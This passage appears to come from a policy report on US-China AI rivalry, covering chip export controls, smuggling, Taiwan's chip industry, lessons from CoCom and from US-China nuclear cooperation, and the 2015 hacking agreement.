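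Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better still on general tests. In October it passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). It was three points behind the best American model, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026).

The gap between Chinese and American models has shrunk more in months than in ability. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about nine points lower on the Epoch index than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and slightly lower than an OpenAI model released more than seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI, the best models with freely downloadable weights, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by eight points on average since January 2026, a gap of only four months.

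The likely reason is that American models are improving faster, so eight points now take less time to gain. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, because the same American lead in ability would leave less time for safety work.

### Have the controls caused the gap?

Despite the controls, Chinese developers have had help from smuggled American chips, American chips rented abroad, and the output of American models, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Training a model on a better model's output is called distillation, and a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of it, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation makes a shortage of chips less damaging, because a developer can benefit from computation already done on someone else's chips.

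In November 2026 Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two clampdowns as a sudden threat to methods that Chinese companies had long relied on. Several companies soon had delays to report:

- **Z.AI (Zhipu):** It postponed its GLM-5.5 model, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).
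- **Tencent and Alibaba:** Tencent delayed its next model, and Alibaba expected slower growth in cloud computing until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).
- **Moonshot:** It expected the usual six months between major models to become 12 or more if it lost all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

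If Moonshot's progress really fell to half its usual speed, a company that was eight months behind would be 14 months behind after a year. But the time between models is only a rough guide to progress, and a company might get other chips within the year. Parekh estimated the American lead at nine months by late November, up from a range of three to six months.

These delays are the best recent evidence that a lack of computing power holds Chinese companies back. They are weaker evidence of the new rule's effect, because the rule gave existing data centres 90 days to get licenses and the companies were losing access to American models at the same time. Beijing also caused part of the shortage, because it was still holding up about 600,000 Nvidia chips in Hong Kong.

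Lind and Mastanduno suggest that controls may even speed up Chinese innovation, because scarcity forces engineers to write more efficient software. They have a point, since CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. But American developers can copy efficient methods, especially when Chinese companies publish them, and apply them on far more chips. Chinese companies also rent chips in Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if they benefited from scarcity.

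### Chinese chips and relaxed sales

China can make advanced chips, but not as well or as cheaply as Taiwan. Export controls keep China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, from buying ASML's best lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Lind and Mastanduno write that SMIC used older machines to make seven- and even five-nanometre chips, while the best Taiwanese plants were making three-nanometre ones. More of SMIC's chips were faulty, which raised the cost of the good ones.

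A buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. One expert whom Lind and Mastanduno quote estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 of Nvidia's weakened H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. This takes more electricity, which China has in abundance, but also more chips, which it lacks.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the export-control bureau told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 output had about 5 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei has expanded since then, and outsiders have never had reliable figures for its output. Still, the shipment waiting in Hong Kong was three times as large as Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2025.

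Judging by those numbers, unrestricted sales could change the balance quickly, but the sales Washington has allowed have not. H200 exports to China were still "minimal" in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, so they cannot explain why that model was so good.

Relaxing limits on chip sales to China has not clearly slowed Huawei. Jensen Huang's main argument for selling to China is that the world should build its AI on American technology. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) combines this argument with a promise that Americans would always get the best chips first and in larger numbers. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it does not accept that arrangement.

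Export controls on chips may therefore affect Chinese self-reliance less than either side of the American debate assumes. Controls on chipmaking machines matter more. Letting China buy H200 chips takes customers away from Huawei for a while, but letting it buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines would help Huawei's suppliers for many years.

### Smuggling and military users

Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. By December 2026 the evidence was strong enough that he told senators, with regret, that smuggling was happening. Lawmakers worried mainly about intermediaries in Southeast Asia and remote access to computers there, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Hendrix reports that senators also asked about Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore.

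In the written statement, Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was passing them to China, and said it had not believed this of Megaspeed. Nvidia has developed software to help detect smuggling, but Huang said no company could stop it alone. The statement gives no estimate of how many chips have reached China.

Other estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Lind and Mastanduno cite reports of $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips early in Trump's second term. They also cite American officials who said that a Chinese buyer could set up a shell company in days, while investigators might need years to expose it.

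Smuggling is a bigger problem for the military aim of the controls than for the commercial one, because a weapons laboratory may need very few chips, while a company training a leading model needs a huge number in one place, with reliable supplies and repairs. According to a *New York Times* investigation that Lind and Mastanduno cite, more than a dozen state-linked Chinese organisations, some of them under sanctions for helping the military, had bought restricted chips. The military used such chips in modelling for nuclear weapons and stealth technology.

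Military users can also download the best Chinese models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, as in some compressed models, the model fits in the memory of about ten H200 chips. A laboratory would want more chips to run it quickly, but smugglers could easily supply them.

The controls are better at limiting how much AI the Chinese military can run, and how good the next Chinese model is, than at keeping the military from having AI at all. These limits matter for work such as analysing data from thousands of sensors, but much less for a single weapon or a small team of hackers.

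### What CoCom achieved

The United States and its allies tried similar export controls against the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal arrangement that eventually had 17 members and ended in 1994. Lind and Mastanduno's history supports neither the most hopeful nor the most dismissive view of such controls.

CoCom probably helped keep Soviet technology behind the West's, though the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, which shows that officials could measure the lead only roughly.

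The Soviet Union got much of the technology it wanted despite CoCom's export controls. About a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology by the early 1980s. CoCom's members also granted each other thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were better.

Two Cold War sales of manufacturing equipment to the Soviet Union had different effects on nuclear stability. In the 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg illegally sold the Soviets equipment that they used to make quieter submarine propellers. This was a serious loss for NATO's navies, but quieter missile submarines are harder to destroy in a first strike, so the sale may have made Soviet retaliation more secure. In the 1970s the Nixon administration had approved the sale of American machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped to make Soviet missiles more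 accurate. Accurate missiles are better at destroying an opponent's weapons in their silos, so the approved sale was arguably worse for stability.

The same test would be useful for AI chips. An export control steadies the nuclear balance if it keeps either side from threatening the other's ability to retaliate. It could upset the balance if it left only the United States able to find the other side's missile trucks and submarines, even though American officials would count that as a success.

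Soviet industry also made poor use of foreign technology. Factory managers had quotas to meet, so they had little reason to try new methods, and military inventions rarely reached civilian companies. Chinese companies compete with each other and have mastered many foreign technologies, including solar panels and batteries. Lind and Mastanduno therefore expect controls to work less well against China. Their argument is persuasive for most goods, but the most advanced lithography machines have so far been an exception because, unlike chips, they are too large to hide and need constant service from their maker.

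CoCom caused quarrels with allies too. In the early 1980s Washington tried to apply its sanctions to European companies helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to fulfil their contracts, and Margaret Thatcher spoke of being "deeply wounded by a friend". The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The allies now have no committee that imposes the same controls at the same time, and Chinese companies have used the delays between American and allied announcements to stockpile chipmaking machines.

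Lind and Mastanduno advise against creating a new CoCom because it would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides. Their evidence also suggests that controls carry a military risk, which supporters often leave out. The United States would need Japan's help to defend Taiwan, so a dispute over chipmaking machines that damaged relations with Tokyo could weaken deterrence more than the machines would strengthen China.

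### Does Taiwan's chip industry prevent a war?

By the usual estimate, Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, nearly all of them at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Using a broader definition, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had made 69 percent of chips below ten nanometres in 2022.

Many Taiwanese politicians and journalists call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield". They argue that China will not attack because it needs the chips, and that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs them even more. Export controls weaken the argument about China. TSMC earned about a fifth of its revenue from Chinese customers in 2019 and about a tenth in 2024, after American rules stopped it from making many advanced chips for them. In a war, China would still lose access to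 many ordinary chips, but it would lose fewer of the advanced chips that matter for AI.

Some critics of the controls conclude that unequal access to chips could make war more likely. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, has argued that if only the United States can use TSMC's best chips, China has less reason to spare the factories that make them. The following numbers illustrate the point by comparing each country's yearly supply of new computing power, on the assumption that a war stops all production in Taiwan and nowhere else.

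| Situation | US supply before | China's supply before | US supply after | China's supply after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy from Taiwan | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Controls on China | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Controls, and new American factories | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Controls, and new Chinese factories | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

In a war, China loses five units without export controls but only one with them, and in the second case it also wipes out an American advantage of five to one. This gives China a motive to destroy or blockade the factories rather than capture them. *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed threatening to blow up the factories during an invasion, but that threat would not deter a government with this motive.

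New American factories would largely remove that motive, because the United States would keep its advantage even if Taiwan stopped producing. But they would also weaken the silicon shield, since Washington would have less economic reason to defend the island. New Chinese factories would be more dangerous, as the last row shows: China loses only one unit in a war, and its supply goes from half of America's to four times America's.

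The order in which the factories open therefore matters. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. Under the 2024 industry estimate, the American share of chips below ten nanometres would rise from almost nothing in 2022 to 28 percent in 2032, while Taiwan's would fall to 47 percent. These figures overstate American independence, because in 2025 AI chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. If Chinese factories improved before the American supply chain was complete, the last row of the table would be the closest description for a few years.

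Taiwan's chip industry probably won't decide whether China attacks, either by deterring an attack or by encouraging one. The Communist Party claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed, and China did not invade then either. An attack that stopped chip production would also badly hurt China's exporters, while existing American data centres would keep running for years. Chips could matter more if Chinese leaders were already close to a decision, especially if they were choosing between an invasion and a blockade.

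### Tighter or looser controls?

Any change to the controls affects both countries' fears. Tighter controls make China less likely to overtake the United States, so they reduce any American motive for preventive war or sabotage. But they increase China's motive, because China would expect to fall further behind.

Under the earlier bargaining numbers, the second effect seems more likely to lead to sabotage than to war. If tighter controls raised the chance of China suffering a 0.3 loss of power from 5 to 10 percent, its expected loss would rise from 0.015 to 0.03, still far below the 0.1 it would lose in a war. Sabotage with an even chance of preventing the loss would have been worth 0.0075 before the change, less than the 0.01 China would probably lose by attempting it, but would now be worth 0.015.

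A longer lead has to be worth that extra risk. So far the safety benefit is mostly hypothetical, because no government policy reserves any of the lead for safety work. Supporters can still defend the controls on military grounds alone, but then they must weigh a modest delay to Chinese military AI against a somewhat stronger Chinese motive to interfere with American AI.

Controls have not prevented diplomacy. Trump and Xi agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026 and met again in November, the month of the new rule on renting chips. A longer-term problem is that any agreement to limit AI would probably require both governments to know how many advanced chips the other has. Washington has some idea of China's total from Nvidia's sales records, but it knows much less about the chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China or that smugglers bring in.

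In the table below, looser controls mean larger sales of chips such as the H200, with chipmaking machines still restricted.

| | Tighter controls | Looser controls |
|---|---|---|
| **American lead** | Probably longer by some months, less so if smuggling grows or Chinese chips improve | Probably shorter, but only if Beijing lets the chips in |
| **Motive for preventive war** | Weaker for the United States, stronger for China; sabotage more likely than war | Stronger for the United States if China catches up, weaker for China |
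| **Cost of war** | Lower for China, which has less access to Taiwan's best chips to lose | Higher for China while it depends on foreign chips |
| **Prospects for agreement** | More for Washington to offer, but less trust and more chips that it cannot count | Less for Washington to offer, but more trust and better knowledge of China's supply |

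## What did US-China nuclear cooperation achieve, and why did it stop?

Nuclear cooperation made China's civilian nuclear material more secure, helped bring China into the nonproliferation system and gave American scientists a rare look at a secret weapons programme. It did little to make Chinese nuclear weapons safer. The two countries' weapons laboratories stopped working together in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Official cooperation on civilian nuclear security lasted much longer but has also broken down.

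*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is the fullest inside account. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, from 1986 to 1997. He helped start the programme he defends, so his claims about its benefits need more checking than his account of who visited whom.

### From physics to weapons laboratories

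American scientists had tried since 1963 to restart the exchanges that ended with China's 1949 revolution. They made little progress until President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972. The first Chinese scientists came to the United States that November, and over the next five years about five delegations a year travelled in each direction. Both governments wanted better relations and a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and they could cooperate usefully on science before they had full diplomatic ties. They established those ties in January 1979 and signed a science and technology agreement the same month.

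The exchanges soon reached people who worked on nuclear weapons. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University, visited Los Alamos with a delegation in July 1978 and gave a talk about an ancient Chinese sword. Few people, even in China, knew that he had close ties to the country's weapons programme. The following year Harold Agnew, then the laboratory's director, had dinner in Washington with another Chinese physicist, Wang Ganchang, without knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb.

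Yang later invited Agnew to China. Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, agreed to come only if he could see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In 1982 he became the first Westerner to see it. He walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. In 1990 Yang arranged for five more Americans to go. The Chinese hosts knew that only two of them were full-time weapons scientists. The other three had links to American intelligence.

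Pan reports in the *Foreign Service Journal* (2026) that these visits later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese nuclear explosions more accurately. Seismometers can detect an underground test from far away, but analysts need to know what surrounded the explosion to estimate its power, because the same explosion shakes hard rock and loose ground differently.

Civilian cooperation also grew. In 1984 China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the US Department of Energy began training Chinese specialists in safeguards, the measurements and records that show whether nuclear material is missing. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories. According to Hecker, these scientists laid the foundation of China's safeguards system.

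### The laboratory programme of the 1990s

Hecker first went to China in March 1994. American laboratories were helping Russia guard its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, and he wanted to know whether China needed similar help. At one civilian institute in Beijing, he found that security was lax or nonexistent.

That May, Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department that China seemed to rely on careful handling to keep its weapons safe. The weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", which means a warhead will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire or a crash. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident.

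The State Department approved contacts between the weapons laboratories in July. In October, Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, at its main site in Mianyang. Their hosts were candid about most things but didn't mention that the academy was testing a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whom Hecker cites, writes that the test demonstrated principles for advanced warheads that later allowed China to put several on one missile.

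The Chinese academy proposed joint work on lasers, shock waves, computing and other science, and was also interested in weapons safety. Washington allowed much less, approving work on the protection and accounting of nuclear material, technologies for verifying agreements, export controls, and energy and the environment. Officials from six agencies supervised the work, and most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about China's possible links to missile and nuclear programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The Energy Department had also turned down a Chinese request to see the Nevada Test Site, although Americans had visited China's test site at Lop Nur twice.

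Joint projects began in 1997. The most important event was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, which showed Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material. Hecker hoped such work would build enough trust for the laboratories to move on to the safety of weapons, but they never did.

### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine-launched missiles. Three years later the House of Representatives set up a committee, led by Christopher Cox, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October 1998 the committee added the nuclear laboratories to its inquiry.

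The committee released an 871-page public version of its report on 25 May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). The committee said China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then in the American ballistic missile arsenal, and would use it in its next generation of weapons.

American intelligence agencies had already supported part of this charge. In April 1999 they concluded, in findings reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88, and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. But the agencies did not know whether China had any blueprints, and thought it had more likely used the information to guide its own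 designs than to copy American ones. They could not tell how much spying had contributed compared with publications, contacts with foreign scientists and China's own research.

In *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique published at Stanford University, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) objected that the committee never made clear how much China had learned on its own or from public sources. They also thought it extremely unlikely that China could turn stolen information into a new generation of weapons without nuclear tests, which it had stopped in 1996. However, the informant's evidence shows that China had the W-88 information by 1995, so it could have used some of it in its last tests.

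The W-88 information could not have leaked through the joint projects, because the first of them began two years after the informant appeared. This timing does not rule out a leak through earlier visits and conversations.

The FBI suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at Los Alamos, of espionage. Prosecutors persuaded a judge to hold Lee in solitary confinement, but never charged him with espionage. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. *The New York Times*, which had done most to publicise the affair, admitted in September 2000 that its coverage had fallen short. Hecker agrees that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, but still considers Lee's security violations egregious.

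The Chinese government broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories, while Congress and American agencies strongly discouraged contact from the American side. The independent panel that reviewed the intelligence findings had warned against this, writing in the Arms Control Association's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel* that the value of such contacts "should not be lost in our concern about protecting secrets".

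### The failed revival and the centre near Beijing

Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker in January 2004 that he wanted to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, would agree only if a senior American official wrote a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, found that the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial".

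Hu explained why the general would not give way. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report, so the scientists whom the country credited with its bomb, missiles and satellites now looked like thieves, sometimes even to their own families. Because of this accusation, Chinese officials needed the letter to call the exchanges beneficial. American officials could not say so because they thought China had stolen secrets, and the letter was blocked.

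Civilian cooperation did recover. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security centre together, which opened outside Beijing in 2016. The centre trains people from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders, respond to attacks and stop smugglers, according to Thorpe of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

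It is uncertain how much of this reached China's weapons sites. Hecker believes that Chinese civilian institutes passed on what they had learned and that security improved greatly at all Chinese nuclear sites. But he writes that the Americans are not sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* credits both independent and joint efforts with improving security in the United States, Russia and China, and the public evidence supports little more than that.

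Unofficial contacts have outlasted most official ones. After leaving Los Alamos, Hecker moved to Stanford and worked with Chinese weapons scientists outside the government programme. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the two sides' joint studies from 2014 to 2020 on preventing nuclear and radiological terrorism. The two sides also compared assessments of North Korea's nuclear programme, which Hecker had visited but most of his Chinese colleagues had not.

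The centre is still running in 2026, but rivalry has "derailed official engagement on nuclear security", according to NTI (2026). In July the centre hosted a Track II dialogue between American and Chinese experts, who could not commit either government to anything. They discussed using AI to detect intruders and track nuclear material, and agreed that humans should stay involved in every decision AI makes at nuclear facilities, Thorpe reports. They also agreed that no state should attack such facilities in wartime.

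### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. A switch inside the weapon stays open and keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code, so a soldier or terrorist who seizes the weapon can't simply set it off. Many modern versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, and designers build them deep into the warhead so that a thief can't bypass them without taking it apart. The United States began adding PALs to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, and those early versions were much simpler.

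A country has good reason to want its rival's nuclear weapons to have locks against unauthorised use, because an unauthorised launch by the rival could kill its people. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Pentagon official John McNaughton described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Soviet Union later developed its own.

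China asked for help when Agnew visited Lop Nur in 1982. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it and said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The officials' reasoning is doubtful because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to get them, and China counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, having tested a bomb before 1967. American secrecy law, which tightly restricts sharing warhead designs, was a more serious obstacle.

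The Clinton administration again considered sharing the locks with China in the early 1990s. It decided against it for fear of revealing too much about American weapons, according to a 2007 *New York Times* article by David Sanger and William Broad. In their 1994 paper, Hecker and his colleagues guessed that China might already have received help from Russia. If so, China got the locks despite the refusals, and American officials lost a chance to learn how well China controlled its weapons.

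### When can rivals share safety technology?

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four cases in which the United States considered giving nuclear safety and security technology to another country. He used government records and interviews to trace how officials decided.

| Case | Technology | Contact between specialists | Outcome |
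|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Simple locks | Little | The United States passed on the idea |
| China, 1990s | Modern locks and warhead safety | Growing but restricted | The United States withheld the technology |
| Russia, 1990s | Complex systems for securing weapons and material | Close and frequent | The United States shared a great deal |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Modern locks | Little | The United States gave other security help but no locks |

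Ding argues that the result of sharing a technology depends largely on how complex it is. A government can describe the idea of a simple lock in a speech or at a conference and let the other side's engineers work out the rest. Complex systems depend on practical knowledge that specialists pick up by working together. Teaching this knowledge may reveal how the teacher's own weapons work, and the learner may have to reveal its weaknesses. Neither side will take that risk without trust, which in Ding's account comes from long technical contact.

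The Chinese request fits this argument. The idea of a coded lock had been public for 20 years when Agnew visited Lop Nur, so his hosts presumably wanted to know how to build one. Pakistan's case shows that the country receiving help must also trust the country giving it. Sanger and Broad reported that Pakistani officials feared an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington turn off their weapons.

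Political cost is a weaker explanation for what the United States chose to share. McNaughton gave that speech just after the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, which suggests that hostility alone was not enough to prevent sharing. But politics explains the end of the Chinese programme much better than complexity does. Accounting for nuclear material was no harder in 1999 than in 1998, and China later resumed learning it from the same American laboratories, mainly through a civilian institute.

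Fear of helping a rival's weapons programme is harder to rule out. Pakistan was outside the Nonproliferation Treaty, so giving it locks could look like accepting its bomb. China had been a nuclear power since 1964, but it had far more to learn than Russia because it had carried out only about 45 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States. Safer warheads may also be easier to keep mounted on missiles in peacetime, which would make an arsenal quicker to use.

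The contrast between Russia and China is the strongest evidence for Ding's view. The technology was complex in both cases, and the United States shared more with Russia, where contact was closer. But Russia was also nearly bankrupt and no longer seemed hostile, and Americans feared that terrorists would get its nuclear material. Four cases are too few to show how much the contact mattered by itself.

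### Did China get the better of the bargain?

Critics say that China used civilian cooperation to strengthen its military and to take business from American companies. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, made this case in *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* (2019), defending the tight limits Washington had placed on civil nuclear exports to China in October 2018. He argued that the Chinese nuclear industry works so closely with the armed forces that cooperating with one means cooperating to some extent with the other. Chinese military hackers had stolen designs for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, and Chinese military programmes were using Western nuclear software to design reactors for ships.

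More recent criticism concerns research. *Containment Breach*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, counted about 4,350 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that involved both Energy Department support and Chinese partners. About 2,200 of them involved China's defence research and industrial base. These counts don't measure how much China's military learned from the work. The committee's chairman proposed a law to cut off funding for such research. It passed the House but did not make it into the annual defence bill after scientists objected that it was too broad, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *China exploits US-funded research on nuclear technology, a congressional report says*.

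Hecker replies that the new report sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report". He accepts that China spied and that it helped, but thinks China built its weapons mainly through its own efforts. In his view, Chinese visitors cared less about particular designs than about how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer models. After 1999 the Chinese academy developed similar strengths without American partners. It now has about 23,000 staff, its own graduate school and facilities that rival American ones in most of the technologies for maintaining weapons without testing them.

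This reply answers the charge of theft better than the charge that China gained a military advantage. If learning how laboratories work was worth more than stealing a design, open exchanges may have helped China's weapons programme more than spies did. Hecker's case therefore depends on what the United States got in return and whether China would have learned the same things elsewhere. China probably would have learned many of them, since thousands of its students attended American universities and the Chinese academy also worked with Russia's weapons laboratories, and was still doing so in 2020.

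The United States gained a lot in return. It received information about Chinese tests, and Pan credits American pressure and help with persuading China to join the Nonproliferation Treaty, stop supplying nuclear goods outside international safeguards and adopt export controls. China was also the first buyer of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, and American engineers learned from the Chinese projects before finishing two AP1000s in Georgia. The export controls have since caused Washington trouble, because China now restricts rare earth exports through the dual-use control system that American experts helped it set up in the 1990s.

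Even the military effect of the espionage is hard to judge. The intelligence agencies concluded that weapons information from all sources had made an important contribution to China's goal of keeping a second-strike capability. Johnston and colleagues note that survivable weapons are less likely to be used first, so the stolen information may have made the nuclear balance somewhat more stable. But the same information could also help China put several warheads on each missile, which would make a first strike more effective.

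### How far the lesson reaches

This history shows that nuclear rivals can work together on dangerous technology without giving away its secrets. Methods for guarding and counting nuclear material are largely separate from bomb designs, so American experts could teach the methods without revealing the designs. It also shows that rivals don't always need a common enemy to cooperate, since the laboratory programme began in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. But Hecker's contacts came from friendships and visits that had started while both countries still feared Moscow, and they probably couldn't have been built so quickly without that shared fear.

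The US-China programme is weaker evidence about cooperation between equals, because China was far behind in the 1990s and Americans could share old lessons without losing much of their lead. The Russian programme is more encouraging, because Hecker says the two sides worked as peers, though Russia was then too weak to be much of a rival. In AI, Chinese companies are months behind American ones rather than decades, so American experts have less to teach and more reason to fear that a safety method will also improve a Chinese model.

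Cooperation also did not clearly restrain China's arsenal. President Clinton said in April 1999 that, partly because of engagement, China had "only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat in the last 15 years", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. China later expanded its arsenal greatly, but most of the growth came two decades after the weapons laboratories stopped working together, and it probably had more to do with Xi's political aims than with the end of that work. Hecker thinks continued contact could have laid the groundwork for arms control talks. It might have, but the unofficial nuclear dialogues that continued did little to reduce mistrust, though they helped each side understand the other's policies better.

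## What do other cases of US-China cooperation show?

The United States and China have made useful agreements on hacking, climate change, public health and military safety despite their rivalry. But most were fragile, and disputes over other matters, especially Taiwan and trade, often interrupted them. None limited a technology as important to military power as AI.

### The 2015 agreement on hacking

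By 2015 Chinese hackers, some of them in military units, had spent years stealing designs and business plans from American companies. The Obama administration charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014. In August 2015, weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, newspapers reported that it was also preparing sanctions. Xi wanted the visit to go well and sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

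On 25 September the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. They also agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for problems with requests for help, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so it would not have forbidden a breach that American officials had found earlier that year, in which hackers, probably Chinese, copied government records on more than 21 million people.

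Neither side could inspect the other, so much of the evidence on compliance came from private security companies. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them on American networks, by 72 groups that the company linked to China. According to The Cipher Brief, FireEye's data showed more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen before the agreement and a handful after it.

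The agreement can't explain the whole fall, which began in mid-2014. If "a handful" means five, about two-thirds of the fall came before the agreement. FireEye credited Xi's military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. Lawfare gave most weight to Xi's efforts to centralise hacking operations and stop officials from misusing state resources. The Strategist suggested that some military hackers may have been stealing for private profit, which would have given Xi his own reasons to stop them.

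Some of the hacking may also have moved elsewhere or become harder to see. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. The Diplomat (2015) cited reports that China's military had slowed its commercial hacking while the Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency, carried on. The Russian company Kaspersky found that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

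A 2015 article in War on the Rocks argued that if Xi meant to keep the promise, Chinese hacking should drop dramatically within weeks. On the figures above, operations fell by about four-fifths after the agreement, a faster decline than before. This is some evidence that the agreement mattered, though the numbers are small and hacking was already declining. The threat of sanctions came so soon before the agreement that nobody can separate their effects.

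The improvement did not last. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that China was still breaking into American companies for commercial information. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*, the report gave no specifics about the incidents after 2015, and the administration was using it to justify tariffs. In July the State Department was still only "monitoring" China's compliance (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). The best public evidence came that December, when American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from dozens of technology companies and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security.

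Even then, a breach was hard to prove. FireEye had seen hackers collect files on navigation technology, which could help either a Chinese company or the Chinese military. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) found fairly little evidence of blatant violations and suggested that the word "knowingly" had encouraged China to use hackers whose links to the government it could deny.

By the end of 2015 the G20 countries had accepted the agreement's rule, and China made similar promises to Britain and later Australia. But Brookings noted that reports of renewed Chinese hacking caused so much ill will in Washington that talks on related subjects might have to start unofficially.

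### Climate change

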